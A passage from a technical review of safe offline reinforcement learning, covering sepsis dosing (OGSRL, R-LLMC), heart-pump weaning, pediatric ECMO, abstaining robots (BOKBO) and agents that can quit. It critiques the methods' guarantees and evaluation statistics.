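One method puts the AI Clinician's approach far below the clinicians, and the other puts it above them. The doubly robust estimate for the AI Clinician has a 95% interval from −0.70 to 1.11, which covers most of the possible range. The doubly robust value for random doses is below −1, which would be impossible even if every patient died. If we ignore the discount, the other estimate for random doses, 0.40, implies that about 30% of patients would die, compared with 15% in the records. The records contain no evidence against this figure, because nobody treats septic patients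 with random doses.

The weights also rely on estimated propensities. These estimates are worst for rare treatments, where errors matter most, as Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*.

### OGSRL keeps a sepsis policy near the records

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, restrict the policy instead. They used 18,923 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III, with 13 changing measurements per patient and continuous doses of fluids and vasopressors. Their method, OGSRL, works as follows:

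1. Learn a region of state-action pairs that contains most of the recorded ones.
2. Learn a model that predicts how a patient's condition changes after each dose.
3. Train a policy in this model, counting each step outside the region as a cost of 1. The expected discounted total of these costs must stay below a limit. Separate limits apply to low blood oxygen and low urine output.

The theory defines the region with a polynomial, but the experiments used a simpler measure based on nearby records. CQL lowers the values of untried actions, while OGSRL also discourages familiar actions that lead to unfamiliar states.

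The restriction raised the trained policy's agreement with clinicians from about 0.004% of decisions to 55%. Estimated mortality was 1.4% for the restricted policy, 4.9% for CQL and 6.3% for standard care. Adding the restriction to CQL raised agreement with clinicians from 79% to 91%, but it raised estimated mortality to 5.5%.

These percentages are not counts of deaths under the new policies. Even the 6.3% for standard care is hard to interpret, because 15% of the septic patients Pei and colleagues selected from the same database died. However, the two groups and definitions differ.

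The theoretical guarantee also has a problem. It says that the policy is likely to stay within the support if the number of records exceeds

√(log(1/δ) / (2g)),

where δ is an allowed probability of error and g is a margin that the analyst chooses. With δ = 0.05 and g = 0.01, this is satisfied by 13 records, in a space with 15 dimensions. Hoeffding's inequality would require log(1/δ)/(2g²), or about 15,000. The published formula appears to have the square in the wrong place.

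OGSRL can't decline to treat a patient. Yan and colleagues contrast it with shielding, in which a monitor blocks unsafe actions as they arise. OGSRL's region limits which policies training can produce, but nothing checks it when the policy is used on patients. If a patient from group C arrived, the policy would still output two doses.

### CORMPO and weaning from a heart pump

Tumay and colleagues studied 379 patients with a small pump that helps the heart move blood. Doctors lower the pump's level step by step as the heart recovers, a process called weaning. The algorithm, CORMPO, chooses a level from 2 to 9 and measures support by the density p of recorded state-action pairs near the proposed one. It changes the reward r to

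r − λ(τ − log p),

where τ is a threshold and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If τ is −10, a pair with a log density of −13 loses 3λ, and one with a log density of −8 gains 2λ.

MOReL and MOPO measure support by the uncertainty of their models. Tumay and colleagues argue that this can penalise a well-recorded situation because patients respond to it unpredictably. Measuring support by data density avoids this problem, but the bonus for common state-action pairs also rewards the policy for doing what doctors usually did, whether or not it worked.

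In six-hour runs of a simulator that its developers had trained on patient records, CORMPO earned a reward of 0.69 for stable blood pressure, heart rate and pulse, compared with 0.56 for the doctors' choices and 0.53 for the best competing method. It almost never changed the pump setting by more than two levels at once. It scored 0.17 for lowering the level while the patient was stable, better than the doctors' 0.05 but worse than the 0.35 of a policy that imitated them.

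The simulator is least reliable for failed weaning, because the records contain few unstable patients with the pump at a low level. CORMPO also has no option to decline, and it uses its density estimate only during training. Hospital staff could in principle use the estimate to refer unusual patients, since fitting it to 13,399 samples took only 0.37 seconds.

### Children on ECMO

In extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a machine takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) used records of 78 children, averaging 80 hours per child. Every hour, its policy decides whether to raise, lower or keep each of four settings, including the blood flow and the oxygen supplied by the ventilator.

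To measure support, they sorted the children's hourly states into 100 clusters and counted how often clinicians made each change in each cluster. A change has support in a cluster if its count there is at least N. The policy then applies SPIBB's rule, using the frequencies of the clinicians' changes in each cluster as the past policy.

| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
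| No restriction | −0.18 | 68% |
| Restricted, N = 5 | −3.04 | 20% |
| Restricted, N = 10 | −3.56 | 11% |
| Restricted, N = 15 | −3.56 | 9% |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.32 | 6% |

The unrestricted policy has the highest estimated value but departs most from the records, so its estimate depends most on extrapolation. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues combined estimated value and agreement with the records into one score, which was highest at N = 5. Agreement with past practice is a poor measure of safety if that practice was bad, and they state that neither value nor agreement establishes that a policy is safe or beneficial.

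The counts overstate how much evidence there is. Each round of training used two-thirds of the children, or about 42 hours of records per cluster. Because consecutive hours from one child are often alike, five records of a change could all come from one patient on one afternoon.

As with SPIBB, the policy doesn't signal when it falls back on the clinicians' frequencies. A child unlike any in the records is still assigned to the nearest cluster, however far away, and the policy uses that cluster's counts.

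### A language model that always recommends a dose

Pei and colleagues built R-LLMC, a sepsis policy that checks for uncertainty each time it makes a recommendation. It chooses among 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors every four hours:

1. A language model trained to imitate clinicians gives each combination a probability, and the system draws eight candidates.
2. A separate value model scores each candidate twice. The gap between its two scores serves as a rough sign of extrapolation.
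3. The system discards candidates whose gap is above a cutoff. If this would discard all eight, it keeps them all.
4. It recommends the remaining candidate with the highest value, using the lower of the two scores. Another language model then writes an explanation.

The third step matters most for patients with little support in the training data. If the combinations that pass the cutoff have a total probability of m under the first language model, the chance that all eight draws fail is (1 − m)⁸. That is about 1 in 65,000 when m is 75%, but 43% when m is 10%. The system is therefore most likely to drop the check when nearly every plausible treatment is uncertain, which is when an abstaining policy would refer the patient. Pei and colleagues describe the cutoff as a preference, not a hard safety constraint.

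Drawing candidates from an imitation of clinicians limits how far the policy can depart from practice. A combination with a probability of 1% in the imitation has at most a 7.7% chance of being recommended, even if the value model always ranks it first. But the language model may give some probability to a treatment that no doctor used in a similar state, so there may be no records of the recommended dose.

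On the 500 test patients, the doubly robust estimate was 0.88 for R-LLMC and 0.67 for clinicians. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.09 to 0.30, and fitted Q evaluation also favoured R-LLMC. Still, the cap on weights applied to almost half of the decisions. A version without the cutoff scored 1.02, above the maximum possible value of 1. At a second hospital, with 571 patients, the estimated improvement was 0.06 and its interval included zero.

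In this design, a clinician makes the final judgement after seeing the recommended dose and the explanation. The explanation model doesn't receive the value model's scores, so she can't learn from the text that all eight candidates failed the check. A diagram in the paper shows a reviewer lowering an excessive fluid dose, but it only illustrates the interface. The study did not test whether real clinicians would catch such errors.

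### BOKBO lets a robot decline

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026), short for "Best of K Bad Options", lets a robot abstain while it works. A policy turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The system adds random noise to the policy's output to create several candidate movements, eight in the main tests, and a scoring function picks the best. Normally the robot would execute this movement even if all the candidates were dangerous. BOKBO adds a small network that predicts the risk of harm, and the robot abstains if the risk is above a threshold.

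In most tests, a simulated robot picked up and placed groceries. Harm mainly meant excessive force. The limit was at least 50 newtons, and higher for objects handled with more force in expert demonstrations. Under a 50-newton limit for every object, 92% of the expert demonstrations with butter would have counted as harmful.

The table shows results with a target of 5%. The plain threshold comes from held-out data without a formal guarantee.

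| Method | Executed | Harm among executed | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 100% | 8.6% | 68% |
| Plain threshold | 79% | 3.4% | 69% |
| BOKBO | 80% | 3.1% | 71% |
| BOKBO, separate threshold for each task | 74% | 3.4% | 69% |

Abstaining can't complete a task by itself, so the success figures presumably cover only executed decisions. If so, BOKBO succeeded on 0.80 × 71% = 57% of all decisions, down from 68% without abstention. The plain threshold did almost as well on average, but its harm rate varied much more, with an interval reaching 14.3%, compared with 6.1% for BOKBO.

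With a 10% target, the robot abstained on 3% of decisions and the median harm rate was 6.1%. With a 1% target and 75 calibration decisions, too few for such a strict limit, it never acted.

### The bound on harm after execution

BOKBO chooses its threshold from n calibration decisions with known outcomes. Let ε be the target. The rule requires that

(number executed and harmful) / n ≤ ε − 1/(n + 1).

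The printed version selects the smallest threshold that satisfies this condition, which would mean never acting, but the intended choice is evidently the largest.

The denominator counts all decisions, including those on which the robot abstains, so the rule limits the probability that the robot both acts and causes harm. Singh and colleagues claim a stronger result, that the probability of harm when the robot acts is at most ε, but this does not follow. If the probability of both acting and causing harm is 5% and the robot acts 78% of the time, the probability of harm when the robot acts is 0.05/0.78 = 6.4%.

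The gap can be much larger if the risk predictor is poor. With 375 calibration decisions and ε = 5%, the rule allows 17 harmful executions. At the base rate of 8.6%, about 32 of the decisions would be harmful. If 17 of these were among the 37 decisions the predictor rated safest, and the 38th was also harmful, the rule would execute those 37 and abstain on the rest, and 46% of the executed decisions would cause harm.

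The proof cites the standard argument for conformal risk control, which limits the average of a loss that never falls as the threshold rises. The number of harmful executions meets this condition, but the harm rate among executed decisions can fall when a higher threshold admits more safe ones. Jin and Egami's policy has a similar joint limit, which they correctly state as a share of all patients.

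In the simulations, the harm rate among executed decisions was still usually below 5%. It stayed within the target in 86% of random splits of the data according to the main table, but in 94% according to another table for what appears to be the same setting. These results are evidence about the tested tasks, but they don't replace the missing proof.

### When the robot should have abstained more

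Singh and colleagues also tried using disagreement among the eight candidates as the measure of risk. Disagreement correlated strongly (0.98) with the amount of noise the system had added, but barely with harm. All eight candidates came from the same network, so their spread did not reflect what the network had failed to learn. When the candidates instead came from the policy's own probabilities, disagreement predicted harm somewhat, though less well than the trained predictor did.

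The robot did not become cautious enough in situations the predictor's data did not cover. When the experimenters increased the noise beyond the calibrated range, the robot executed 84% of decisions instead of 78%, and the harm rate rose to 8.7%, about the same as without abstention. In another test, they left three of the ten tasks out of the predictor's training data. The harm rate was 9.4% on the hardest of these, moving a ketchup bottle.

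An average over tasks also hid differences between them. With one threshold for all tasks, the harm rate on the ketchup task stayed within the target in only 71% of splits. Using a separate threshold for each task raised the lowest figure for any task to 93%, but the robot abstained more often. Each threshold requires enough calibration data for its task, so this method can't help with a task that the robot has never seen.

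### Agents that can quit

Some language-model agents act through software tools, for example by sending email or moving files. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gives such an agent an extra action, quitting, which ends the task with a message that the agent can't proceed safely. Unlike MOReL's HALT state, which exists only during training, quitting is available while the agent is in use.

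*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* uses ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates the tools and their effects. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, scores the results for safety and helpfulness, so an agent that quits every task can't do well on both.

For example, suppose an agent would cause harm in 20 of 100 tasks, and it quits 30 tasks, including 15 of the harmful ones. It then causes harm in 5 tasks and leaves 15 harmless tasks undone. If it had quit 30 tasks at random, it would have caused harm in about 14 tasks and left about 24 harmless tasks undone. Random quitting is a useful comparison because, in the CoinRun experiments, random requests for help did better than requests based on uncertainty.

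An agent that quits partway through a task may do more damage than one that finishes, because quitting doesn't reverse its earlier actions. For example, it might delete the old copies of some files and then quit before saving the new ones.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests whether vision-language models, which interpret both images and text, abstain when they should while planning for robots. Its eight categories include instructions that refer to a missing object, rest on a false premise, contradict themselves or require something the robot can't do. The models often acted when they should have abstained. More training data would not make an impossible instruction possible, so a policy could need to decline even if its training data supported every movement well. Asking the user a question, by contrast, might resolve an ambiguous instruction.

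### From simulators to patients

None of these studies reports live use. The medical results come from past records or from simulators built from those records, BOKBO ran only in a physics simulator, and ToolEmu uses imitation tools. Claims about estimated value and simulated harm therefore have some experimental support, but whether these systems would make patients or robots safer in practice remains untested.

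Better simulators may help researchers compare methods before a live test. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) combines simplified equations for human physiology with neural networks trained on MIMIC-III. It lets policies choose both a treatment and when to treat next, and includes a version of CQL with additional penalties for poorly supported states and actions. It can simulate the result of any dose for any simulated patient. But each simulated patient is trained on one real patient's records, so the response to a dose that patient never received depends on the equations and the network's extrapolation.

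Live tests are hardest to justify where there is the least evidence to support them. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues consider it unethical to experiment with new strategies on children whose lives depend on current care, but also say that a policy needs prospective validation before clinical use. A silent trial, in which clinicians don't see the policy's recommendations, could provide part of that validation. Researchers would record how often the policy disagreed with clinicians or fell back on their past choices. The trial would not show how patients would have fared under the recommended treatment.

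A randomised trial could test whether following the policy saves lives among adults with sepsis. If Yan and colleagues' estimates of 6.3% and 1.4% mortality were correct, a trial with about 235 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a smaller fall, from 15.2% to 13%, would require about 3,900 patients in each group. Even a trial of that size could miss harm to a rare kind of patient, so the hospital would still need a rule for when to ignore the policy's advice.
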